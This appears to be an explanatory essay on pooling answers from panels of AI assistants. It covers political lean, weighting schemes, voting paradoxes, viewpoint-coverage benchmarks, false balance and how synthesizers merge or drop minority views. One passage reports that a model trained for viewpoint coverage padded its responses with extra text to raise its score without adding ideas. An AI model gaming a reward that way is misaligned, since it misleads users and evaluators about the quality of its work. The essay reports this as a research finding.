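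*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models with 184 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament, using a policy questionnaire that the politicians had answered to inform voters. All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of parliament's centre, and a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. Leading models from different families agreed with each other more (92.3 out of 100) than politicians from the same party did (88.6). The midpoint of such a panel therefore differs from the midpoint of Swiss opinion, and adding a model from another country would hardly move it.

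Correcting the lean by hand is risky because it may differ on the next set of questions. Barmettler also gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. This time, most of the models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. Their votes matched the public's in between 60% (Grok) and 98% (GPT-5.4) of the referendums, though they may have had access to some of the results, since the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A rightward correction based on the questionnaire might have moved some of these votes further from the centre.

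### Who belongs on the panel

The average also depends on who chose the members. Suppose someone adds three closely related models from one company to the five assistants above, with scores of +9, +10 and +11. The total rises from −32 to −2, and the average of all eight is −0.25. The panel now looks nearly balanced, although the original five answers haven't changed and it has gained only one new perspective. Three extra models at −12 would have moved the average to −8.5 instead. Three similar models can change a vote just as easily, turning a 3–2 majority for a policy into a 5–3 majority against it.

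*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that it is relatively easy to copy a model and make small changes to it, so adding near-copies to a panel takes little effort. Voting theorists have designed rules that stop near-identical candidates, called clones, from distorting an election. But these rules don't correct for duplicate voters, which a panel may have, and a rule that treats all voters equally has to count every one of them.

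Unequal weights can solve this, but someone has to decide what the weights should represent. Suppose seven models vote on whether the state should ban hateful speech. Three models from one American company and one from another say no. Two models from different Chinese companies and one from a French company say yes.

| One vote for each | Result | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4–3 against | A company that releases more models deserves more influence |
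| Company | 3–2 in favour | Each company has one viewpoint, which counts equally however few people use its products |
| Country | 2–1 in favour | A model speaks for its maker's country |
| User | Against, if most people use the first American company's models | People choose an assistant because they share its values |
| Inhabitant of the maker's country | In favour, because China has about four times as many people as the United States | A model speaks for a whole population, including people who never use it |

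Weighting by country has problems even for an international question, where it may look fairest. Models from the same country often differ, and China's rules on political content make it doubtful that a Chinese model reflects Chinese public opinion. Countries without a model on the panel get no vote. Weighting by number of users treats popularity as agreement, although people may choose an assistant because it is free, writes good code or came with their phone. A survey is a better way to learn what a population thinks than any weighting of AI assistants.

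Yuan and colleagues calculated each model's weight from the answers, with good reason, because one model with extreme scores can dominate a plain average. Their models scored how acceptable an action was from 0 to 1, and mostly gave cautious scores near the middle. If four models average 0.55, a fifth that answers 0 lowers the average to 0.44, and one that answers 1 raises it to 0.64, so the fifth model alone determines whether the panel approves. When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, the plain average agreed more closely with the fake model than with any of the four real ones, under all five moral theories they tested.

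Yuan and colleagues' method gives more influence to models that consistently separate the actions the panel accepts from those it rejects. This left the random model with almost no influence, but such a method can't reliably distinguish noise from principled dissent. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for "coherence over correctness". They also retrained Llama 2 13B, the model that agreed least with the group, to bring it closer to the consensus. Its agreement with the group on duty-based ethics rose from 38 to 59 on a scale up to 100. If a lone model had correctly rejected an action that the others accepted, the same retraining could have led it to accept the action too.

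*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes another way to estimate models' reliability without an answer key, and tests it on 1,560 questions that do have one. Nobody can test weights for contested moral questions this way, because those questions have no answer key.

### When majorities contradict themselves

A panel can reach inconsistent conclusions even if each member is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose a user asks three assistants whether a city should ban cars from its centre. All three agree that it should if and only if two conditions hold: a ban would greatly reduce deaths from air pollution, and preventing those deaths matters more than drivers' freedom.

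| | Would a ban greatly reduce deaths? | Does preventing them matter more than drivers' freedom? | Should the city ban cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant B | No | Yes | No |
| Assistant C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise has two supporters, but only C accepts both. A tool that polls the assistants on the conclusion will advise against the ban, while one that polls them on the premises and works out the conclusion from the results will recommend it. If a tool reports all three majorities, the user will read that a ban would save many lives, that this matters more than drivers' freedom, and that the city shouldn't ban cars. None of the assistants gave that combination of answers. In another of List and Pettit's examples, majorities accept three premises while every voter rejects the conclusion.

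List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of voters' judgments, provided each voter is consistent, and that treat all voters equally and all propositions in the same way. No such rule can guarantee a collective set of judgments that answers every question, contains no contradictions and includes everything that follows from it.

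Rankings cause a similar problem. Suppose a government has money to spare, and three assistants rank the ways to use it:

- A: lower taxes, better hospitals, less debt
- B: better hospitals, less debt, lower taxes
- C: less debt, lower taxes, better hospitals

Of three assistants, A and C prefer lower taxes to better hospitals, A and B prefer better hospitals to less debt, and B and C prefer less debt to lower taxes. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whatever the panel recommends, two assistants prefer something else. If a tool compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the order decides the result. Less debt wins if the tool starts with taxes and hospitals, but lower taxes win if it starts with hospitals and debt.

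With three assistants and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if three or more voters rank the options at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere in the majority's preferences approaches 100% as the number of options grows. Assistants don't rank options at random and are often alike, so cycles are probably rarer on real panels.

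Kenneth Arrow, an economist, showed in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no method can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
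- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

The theorem rules out any method that meets all five conditions for every possible combination of the assistants' rankings. Many combinations still produce a clear winner.

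### Ways around the paradoxes

Majority votes stay consistent if an odd number of voters can line up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. The majority's view is then the view of the voter in the middle. Many panels may meet this condition, since assistants tend to differ less than people do. But in the example with five scores, the assistant in the middle is the one at −8, so the panel's verdicts would be consistent because they would all be that assistant's verdicts.

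Asking for scores instead of rankings can avoid Arrow's result, but adding the scores assumes that a 7 from one assistant means the same as a 7 from another. A tool can also always deliver a consistent answer by giving one "chairman" model the final say, but the other assistants' answers then serve only as input to the chairman's.

The tool could also accept only answers with very broad support. List and Pettit report that, for three connected questions, contradictions can't arise if every accepted answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes. On a panel of three this means unanimity, so the tool would give the user no answer about the car ban.

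Voting only on the premises produces a consistent conclusion and gives reasons for it. According to the encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, whether it is also more accurate depends on whether the voters are better at judging the premises or the conclusion. This can favour voting on the premises when they are factual. But the second premise about the car ban is a value judgment, and a majority of assistants has no more authority to settle that than to settle the ban itself.

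Reporting the split avoids these paradoxes because the tool doesn't have to give a single verdict. It could report that two of the three assistants predict a ban would greatly reduce deaths, that two rate such a reduction as more important than drivers' freedom, and that only one makes both claims and supports the ban. The user can then see where the assistants disagree. The split still counts only AI products, so a 2–1 result doesn't show how the city's residents are divided.

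### Pooling the facts and displaying the values

A tool is more useful if it separates the factual part of a question from the value part before combining any answers. For the minimum wage, it could first ask each assistant how many jobs a given rise would eliminate. If the estimates are 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000, the tool can report the average, 30,000, and the range. It can then present the main views on how many lost jobs higher pay would justify, with the reasons for each, without averaging or counting them.

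A reader who would accept the rise if no more than 40,000 jobs were lost can see that the average estimate is within that limit and the highest is above it. A reader whose limit is 5,000 can see that all three estimates exceed it. Both can use the pooled estimate without adopting the panel's values.

This separation fails when a question that looks factual contains a value judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the safety of a technology as an example of a factual question for an expert panel. Experts can estimate how many people a technology will kill, but calling it "safe" also requires a view on how many deaths are acceptable. A tool can often fix this by asking only for the estimate, but that doesn't help when people disagree about which measure matters. Jobs lost, hours cut and changes in family income are all factual measures of a minimum wage's effects, and a tool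 that reports only one of them favours the people who care most about it.

People also disagree about which claims are premises. One person may start from the view that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and conclude that eating meat is wrong. Another may be certain that eating meat is acceptable and conclude that animal suffering must matter less. List and Pettit point out that a group has no independent way to tell which propositions it should treat as premises. A tool that always starts with general principles therefore favours the first person's way of reasoning.

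Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about what the question refers to. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight laboratories in two countries place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on 21-point scales. The models' overall agreement was high (0.86, where 1 is perfect), though Gara warns that a shared bias could also produce such agreement.

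The models disagreed most about parties' attitudes to the state's basic political order. If a party had overthrown one regime and was now defending its replacement, the models gave the same account of events but applied the question to different regimes. Gara traces about two-thirds of the widest disagreements on this question to interpretation, and argues that a more precise definition can't remove them because choosing the regime is itself a political judgment. Averaging scores from opposite ends of the scale would describe the party as neutral, which is wrong on either interpretation. A tool could instead pose separate questions about the old and new regimes, pool the answers to each, and let the reader decide which matters.

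## Showing the answers side by side to cover more viewpoints

A panel can show a reader which positions people take on a question of value and why, even though its vote can't settle the question. The simplest way to show these positions is to print every answer in full, side by side. A minority position then can't lose a vote or disappear when a synthesizer merges the texts. This helps the reader only if the answers contain different views that people actually hold.

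### What counts as covering a view

Any score for viewpoint coverage needs a definition of "reasonable". *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and an ideal response would include the whole set.

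Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints on question x, the coverage of model M's answer is:

coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

Here |W(x)| is the number of viewpoints, and the sum counts the viewpoints y that the answer covers. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well the answer represents them. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

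One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights to bear arms. The participants held six distinct viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers only two of them, the view that stricter laws would reduce violence (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed view that accepts some regulation but affirms the right to own guns (about 5%). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weight each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it, which gives this answer a weighted coverage of 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66.

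The unweighted score counts a view held by 5% of people as much as one held by 61%, while the weighted score barely penalises an answer for leaving out a small minority's view.

### What eight models covered together

For the full study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the national population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of the 60 questions were political and came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of slant. The other 45 were about general values, such as "Is piracy theft?" and "Should children look after parents in their old age?"

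Each participant received three questions and, for each one, wrote their view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint, so the list of viewpoints came from participants' votes rather than from a researcher or a model. The groups seem to reflect real disagreements, since people approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

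The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Adjusted for question difficulty, their scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to about 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model whose answers satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.530. Many answers therefore failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view.

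The researchers then counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it. The score rose to 0.687 (0.768 when weighted), which means the eight answers together covered about two-thirds of the viewpoints, compared with about two-fifths for a typical single answer. This is the most direct measurement so far of what combining assistants could add. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were still missing from all eight answers.

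The gain varied greatly between questions, as three of the political ones show.

| Subject | Viewpoints | Model that satisfied the most people | What a further model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 6 | o4-mini: two views, held by 66% | Nothing, because no other model covered any view |
| Climate policy | 4 | o4-mini: one view, held by 80% | Llama 4 Maverick: one view, held by 5% |
| Transgender rights | 3 | Llama 3.3: one view, held by 81% | GPT-4.1: one view, held by 17% |

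The choice of assistants for a panel matters more than their number. On transgender rights, for example, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 together covered the views of 98% of participants, while a panel of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemma, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 would have covered none of the three views.

A user could hardly have known which assistant to choose. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions (0.358) but was significantly below average on the others. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest coverage on the political questions (0.219) but the highest on the others (0.492). This is a good reason to ask more than one assistant, even if the best one for a given question would have been nearly enough.

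### How much of the gain is real

The pooled score of 0.687 applies to someone who reads all eight answers, and most people may not read that many. The study doesn't report a score for the smaller panels that consumer tools usually query. The people who rated each answer also already held the view in question, so they could recognise it in a sentence or two that someone new to it might miss.

Luck also inflates the pooled score. About 60 people rated the answers to each question, and they split into an average of seven to ten groups, some tiny. On gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 viewpoints. The reported percentages imply that two viewpoints accounted for 50 of the 61 participants, leaving 11 people for the other 11 viewpoints.

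When only one person represents a viewpoint, a single generous rating is enough to cover it. Suppose someone with an unusual view has a one-in-five chance of giving any given answer a 4 or a 5. If the ratings are independent, the chance of covering that view rises from 20% with one answer to 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, with eight. In practice, someone who rates one answer generously probably rates the others generously too, so coverage is inflated by less than this.

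The weighted score is a useful check because lone participants hardly affect it. It rose from 0.530 for the best single model to 0.768 for the pool. The unweighted score rose only slightly more, from 0.433 to 0.687 (before the adjustment for difficulty), so luck probably explains only part of the gain.

The results may not apply to other countries, because all the participants were English-speaking Americans. The study can't show, for example, how well the same panel would cover Indians' and Pakistanis' views on Kashmir. On such a question, which countries are represented on the panel might matter more than it did here.

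The models date from early 2025, but three later ones did not do much better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how the participants would have rated the later models on the political questions. It predicted coverage of 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest of all 11 models. These predictions are rougher than human ratings, and the method overestimated coverage by 0.10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

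People also often reveal their own view when they ask a question, whereas OvertonBench's questions are worded neutrally. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the model was given the user's own belief. If a user sends "I think rent control is a disaster, what do you think?" to four assistants, all four may leave out some of the case for rent control.

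In the published peer reviews of the work by Mundada and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the Reddit measure mostly records whether a view is present in a discussion, not how common it is, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. These weaknesses affect which views the method looks for, but they don't explain why the same model would cover fewer of them after learning what the user believes.

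### More models or more answers from one model

The most important gap in OvertonBench is that it does not compare the eight answers from different models with eight answers from one model, or with one answer eight times as long. Eight answers contain more text than one, so they might cover more views even if they all came from the same model. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell whether using different models helps.

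Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, made this kind of comparison on creative tasks. People and models listed uses for a rope, named ten unrelated words or wrote very short Harry Potter stories. The researchers compared the responses using embeddings and counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close enough to it in meaning. For example, a model's "lasso cattle" covers a person's "lasso cows and steer". As a baseline, they measured what share of one group of people's responses a second group of people covered.

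The experiment used five small open-weight models, each at a low and a high temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), for a total of ten configurations. It compared a mixture of all ten with single configurations that produced the same total number of responses.

| Responses compared | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Harry Potter stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single configuration | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.467 |
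| Best single configuration | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.553 |
| Mixture of ten, same total | 0.561 | 0.676 | 0.544 |
| All responses from all ten, ten times the total | 0.744 | 0.793 | 0.695 |
| Another group of people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |

The mixture beat the average configuration on every task, but it beat the best one only on the unrelated words task, by just 0.010. Similarly, having a panel of models vote on questions of fact protects users from a poor choice of model but rarely does much better than the best model. As Yang and colleagues added models and kept all their responses, each new model covered fewer human responses that the earlier ones had missed. Even with ten times as many responses, the models covered less than people did.

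Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 more than doubled average coverage on the rope and word tasks. Some of the extra variety was of little use, because more of the responses resembled nothing that people had written.

The models were worst at covering unusual responses. Across the three tasks, the best configuration covered 62% to 75% as much as people did overall, but only 24% to 41% as much among the least typical 30% of human responses. A panel might likewise repeat the familiar positions on a contested question and still miss the rare ones.

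That comparison has limits, because suggesting uses for a rope isn't political and governments have no stake in the answers. Companies sometimes train assistants to take particular positions on sensitive subjects, so a panel of assistants from several countries could add more variety on Taiwan than these models did on the rope task. The creative tasks are probably a better guide to questions that no company has given special attention. On those questions, several answers from one assistant may cover nearly as much as one answer from each of several assistants.

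### Asking one assistant for several views

A user can also ask one assistant to present more than one view. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) tested a one-line instruction: "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives for the following instruction." It compared this with a system closer to a panel, which combined a general model with several smaller ones, each tuned to the writing of a different community.

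*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) compared both approaches with a model trained to cover a range of perspectives. During training, the model writes several responses to the same question, each with a list of perspectives. A program matches each response's perspectives one-to-one with a reference list and rewards the response for the share of that list it covers. The response also earns a smaller reward if its perspectives differ from one another. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

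The researchers tested the systems on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of human raters:

| System | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 0.337 |
| Community models, merged by Qwen3-14B | 0.389 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 0.441 |

A strong model with a suitable prompt covered more viewpoints than the merged community models did, and a small model with special training came close to it. This suggests that several models may not be necessary. However, it isn't a fair test of a panel of leading assistants, because the community models were small and a synthesizer merged their texts, which can lose views. The 0.441 figure also isn't comparable with the pooled 0.687, because the test was different and the judge was a model.

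Training helped less on unfamiliar material. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 27.3 with prompting to 47.2 with training on the researchers' own test, which resembled the training data, and from 0.337 to 0.428 on OvertonBench. A model also generated the reference perspectives in the training data, and people reviewed them, so training for coverage can pass on that model's selection of perspectives.

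Another method is to give the model personas. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) draws them from government survey data so that together they match the make-up of the country. Copies of a model play these people and discuss a question under a moderator. The survey data can make the mix of ages and backgrounds realistic, but the model still has to predict what such people would say.

A test on book reviews suggests that personas help somewhat. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared readers' reviews on Goodreads with reviews written by models. Personas made GPT-4.1 mini's reviews less repetitive, and some combinations of model and prompt came close to the full range of human perspectives. Rarer perspectives still appeared much less often in the models' reviews than in the human ones.

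Developers can also tune separate models to political camps. David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, trained one version of a GPT model on left-leaning writing and another on right-leaning writing. With the Institute for Cultural Evolution, an American think tank, he then made DepolarizingGPT, which shows three answers to each question: one from the left, one from the right and one that tries to integrate them. This guarantees a contrast that three ordinary assistants may not provide, since most lean the same way. But it fixes the number of sides in advance. Americans in the OvertonBench study held six views on gun control, and standard left and right answers could leave out most of them.

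Asking one assistant is cheaper than running a panel, and the reader gets a single list instead of several essays to compare. But one company's choices affect the whole list. If DeepSeek won't present the case for Tibetan independence, asking it for more views won't help, while an American assistant might supply it. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found a similar limit in most models when they tested political roles. A sensible combination is to ask two or three assistants from different countries for several views each.

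### Views that nobody holds

Coverage alone is easy to inflate, because an answer that lists 50 positions will probably include most of the real ones. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair it with validity:

coverage = views in the answer that people hold / all the views that people hold

validity = views in the answer that people hold / all the views in the answer

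Suppose people hold six views on a subject, and one assistant lists only three of them. Its coverage (the share of those six views that it lists) is 3/6, and its validity (the share of its listed views that people hold) is 3/3. Two more assistants together add one more of the six views and four that nobody holds. The panel's coverage rises to 4/6, but its validity falls to 4/8, and the reader can't tell which four views are real. Adding an assistant can raise a panel's coverage but never lower it, so a company that advertises only coverage can keep adding assistants without risking a worse figure.

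Fu and colleagues observed the effect of this incentive when they removed the reward for distinct perspectives. The model's responses kept getting longer during training, because extra text could raise its coverage score even when the text contained no new idea.

Repeated answers can mislead readers, just as near-identical models can distort a vote. When three of the four answers on a screen make the same argument in different words, that argument can look like the majority view. A better display would group the answers by position and list the assistants under each one.

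Grouping the answers automatically is hard. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested models on arguments from the debating site Kialo and from Reddit. The models tended to overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before rejecting its conclusion. A model that groups a panel's answers could therefore list "cars are useful, but the centre should ban them" as a separate position from "the centre should ban cars", or even count it as support for cars. The most reliable check is the one used in OvertonBench, in which people who hold a view say whether the text represents them. A company can do this for a sample of questions, though not for every one.

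### Why broad coverage can look slanted

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models people perceived as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. For the seven models and 15 political questions that their study shared with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's, the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41. This is a reason for caution about building a balanced panel from the assistants that seem most neutral.

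According to the researchers, an answer can seem neutral because it offers one bland, centrist position that nobody finds biased but in which few people find their own view. The best example of the opposite is o4-mini, which had the highest coverage on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model. Gemini 3 Pro may also fit the researchers' explanation, since its predicted coverage was the lowest of all and Americans had rated other Gemini models as close to neutral.

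Another possible explanation for o4-mini is that its high weighted coverage comes from agreeing with a large group rather than presenting many sides. On climate policy, it covered only the view that the government should regulate emissions, which 80% of participants held. An answer that openly takes a popular left-of-centre position will satisfy many people and also look left-leaning.

A correlation of −0.41 across only seven models could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't prove that neutrality reduces coverage, but it shows that ratings of slant can't replace measuring coverage directly. If outspoken assistants with opposite leanings exist, a panel of them could cover more viewpoints than a panel of cautious ones.

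### False balance

On questions of fact, covering more viewpoints can mislead readers even when people really hold those views. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff of climate change coverage in leading American newspapers found that journalists who followed the norm of balance had often given similar attention to the scientific consensus that people were warming the planet and to the few sceptics who disputed it. Each article could look fair on its own, but together they made scientists seem far more divided than they were.

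Sorensen and colleagues cite this study when they warn that a badly defined Overton window can produce false balance. Their definition allows this, because an answer can count as reasonable if large parts of the population agree with it, whatever the evidence. Suppose a quarter of a country's people believe recent warming is entirely natural. If a test treats that belief as one of two viewpoints, an accurate answer that satisfies only the other group has a coverage of 0.5, while an answer that satisfies both groups by presenting the causes as an open question has a coverage of 1.

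OvertonBench mostly avoids this problem by asking about values, and its designers tried to exclude questions that factual knowledge could settle. But a few of its 60 questions are still largely factual, such as "Are there aliens?" and "Does social media cause harm to young people?" On these, an answer earns a high score partly by pleasing people who may be mistaken.

Showing answers side by side can create false balance because each answer gets equal space. If three assistants accept that people are warming the planet and a fourth denies it, the denial fills a quarter of the screen, far more than its share of scientific support. Counting how many assistants agree doesn't solve this, because a 3–1 split doesn't measure the evidence. Assistants also share many of their mistakes, so even an answer all four give can be wrong.

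Sorensen and colleagues suggest presenting the support or certainty for each answer along with its content, though they note that language models struggle to do this. Together with the separation of facts from values, that suggestion leads to a two-part rule for a panel display:

- If evidence can settle a claim, the display should state what the evidence supports and how strongly, using sources outside the panel. It can include dissenting claims, but it should describe how little or how much support they have.
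- If a claim depends on values, the display should give each reasonable position its own space, in words that its supporters would accept, however many assistants mention it.

Under this rule, a display on whether a country should introduce a carbon tax would give one account of whether people are causing global warming, since the evidence is clear. It would give a range of estimates for how much the tax would reduce emissions and explain why they differ. It would then set out the competing views on how much people today should pay to protect people in the future, and on who should bear the cost.

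Deciding when the evidence is clear enough is the hard part. If the tool leaves that decision to a model, a misconception that the assistants share could become the official account at the top of the page. Leaving it to scientific bodies works only if they have examined the question and are right. A tool that is too strict about which answers it shows can also mislead readers. The evidence about how the virus behind Covid-19 first reached people is inconclusive, so both a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals count as reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' first test. A display that showed only the hypothesis most assistants preferred would avoid false balance but make that hypothesis seem more certain than it is. It should show both, with the strength of the evidence for each, and make clear that the question remains open.

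## Merging the answers into one text and letting the assistants debate

Four full answers take time to read, and the reader has to work out where they conflict. Many panel tools therefore finish by having a synthesizer write a single text. Unlike a vote, a synthesizer can combine a good argument from one answer with a missing fact from another. But it also leaves things out, and the reader of the final text usually can't tell what.

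### From four answers to one text

Suppose a user asks a panel whether their country should build new nuclear power stations. Assistants A and B say yes, because nuclear power emits little carbon. C says yes, but only if the builders can avoid the cost overruns of past projects. D says no, because it is wrong to leave dangerous waste to people who can't consent to it. A synthesizer might write that nuclear power is a valuable source of low-carbon energy, although cost and waste remain concerns. That sentence mentions every subject the assistants raised, but it leaves out C's condition and D's conclusion, and it reduces D's moral objection to a minor drawback of a policy that the text supports.

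A view can also disappear before the synthesizer reads anything. If D had refused to answer, a tool that passes on only completed answers would omit the refusal, and the reader would miss a possible sign that D's maker treats the subject as sensitive.

Some tools, such as LLM Council, then have the assistants rank one another's answers. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this step by itself. Five assistants, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, ranked all five answers to each of 25 prompts, in shuffled order and without names. Over five runs, Claude's answers had the highest average score (3.49, where 3 is average) and Mistral's the lowest (2.33). Khan excluded cases in which a model gave no response, and acknowledges that this may have biased the results.

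The ranking criteria included clarity and conciseness, so a careful answer with several qualifications could easily rank below a blunt one. Khan stresses that the scores show how models ranked the answers, not whether the answers are correct. In LLM Council, the chairman sees the rankings along with the answers, so it may discount a low-ranked answer before considering its arguments.

The merged text depends heavily on the synthesizer's instructions. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) includes a prompt for merging several answers. If the answers disagree and the synthesizer can't resolve the conflict from their contents, it must omit the disputed claim or mark it as uncertain. It must also remove repetition, choose the clearest phrasing and output only the final answer.

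These rules suit recipes better than contested questions. On nuclear power, the synthesizer could follow all of them by dropping D's objection, since the other answers don't resolve it. Marking the objection as uncertain would be little better, because people dispute it on moral grounds, not for lack of evidence. The rule about clear phrasing could also lead the synthesizer to cut necessary qualifications. "Nuclear power cuts emissions" is clearer than "nuclear power cuts emissions if it replaces coal rather than wind", but it is less accurate.

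The order of the answers may matter too. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models, including GPT-4, chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. If a model chose the first-listed text both times, or the second-listed text both times, its choice depended on position rather than content. This happened for 8% to 84% of items, depending on the model and the task, with a median of 40%.

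Summarizing answers seems less sensitive to their order than choosing among them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports no meaningful effect from changing the order of the opinions that models summarized. A synthesizer that picks the best answer and builds on it is therefore probably more sensitive to order than one that works through all the answers.

### How much of a minority view survives

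The same study has the best data on how fairly models summarize opposing opinions. The researchers collected Americans' opinions on ten public questions, had 18 models summarize them, and trained a small program to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a person would feel a summary represented their opinion. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, they collected 1,000 opinions each and asked respondents whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them.

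All the models represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. On average, these scored lower than other opinions, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

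These gaps are small but consistent, and the program that measured them matches people's ratings only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48). The two kinds of minority opinion hardly overlapped. People who felt they were in a minority often expressed common opinions tentatively, for example that more data was needed. The researchers suggest that models overlook such opinions because they are expressed with less confidence. If so, a hedged answer on a panel could also be overlooked.

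A summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most of them, but a synthesizer can also lose a lot when it merges only three or four answers from a panel. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer 100 research questions without searching the web. Grok 4.6 then merged the answers in two steps. It first wrote notes on their claims, agreements and conflicts, then wrote the final text in a separate call, using only the question and the notes.

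The benchmark lists the points that a good answer to each question should contain, so the researchers could check which of them the merged text included. When only one of the three answers contained a point, the final text included it 51.1% of the time, or 43.7% when a model merged the answers directly, without notes. Both methods therefore lost about half of the useful points that only one assistant contributed.

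A few of these losses may be errors by the model that graded the texts, but the figures still suggest that merging could reduce viewpoint coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that eight answers together covered about two-thirds of people's viewpoints when they counted everything in all eight texts. A merged text that dropped half of the points made by only one assistant would cover much less.

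Some tools group the answers by meaning and return one from the largest group, without merging any. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) uses this method and warns that it discards the minority view "without any signal that a choice was made". This made little difference in that study, because its one small model gave similar answers every time. On a varied panel, the method would remove D's answer about nuclear waste entirely.

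### Does a synthesizer prefer its own answers?

Whichever method the tool uses, one company's model usually produces the final answer. If that model also wrote one of the original answers, it might favour that one. Żatuchin tested this by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models each chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model, which was sometimes the chooser itself. Żatuchin calculated how often each model would be expected to choose its own text, given how often the other models chose that text and how strongly the chooser favoured model-written text in general.

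The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than this prediction, and the margin of error (−0.8 to 4.6) includes zero. But all five strongly favored model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

Other experiments have found self-preference. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models preferred their own summaries, with bias scores of 0.26 and 0.24, where 0 means no preference. Further training on human writing removed most of the bias. Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered factual questions using two passages, one written by a model. The models preferred their own passages by 14.8 points.

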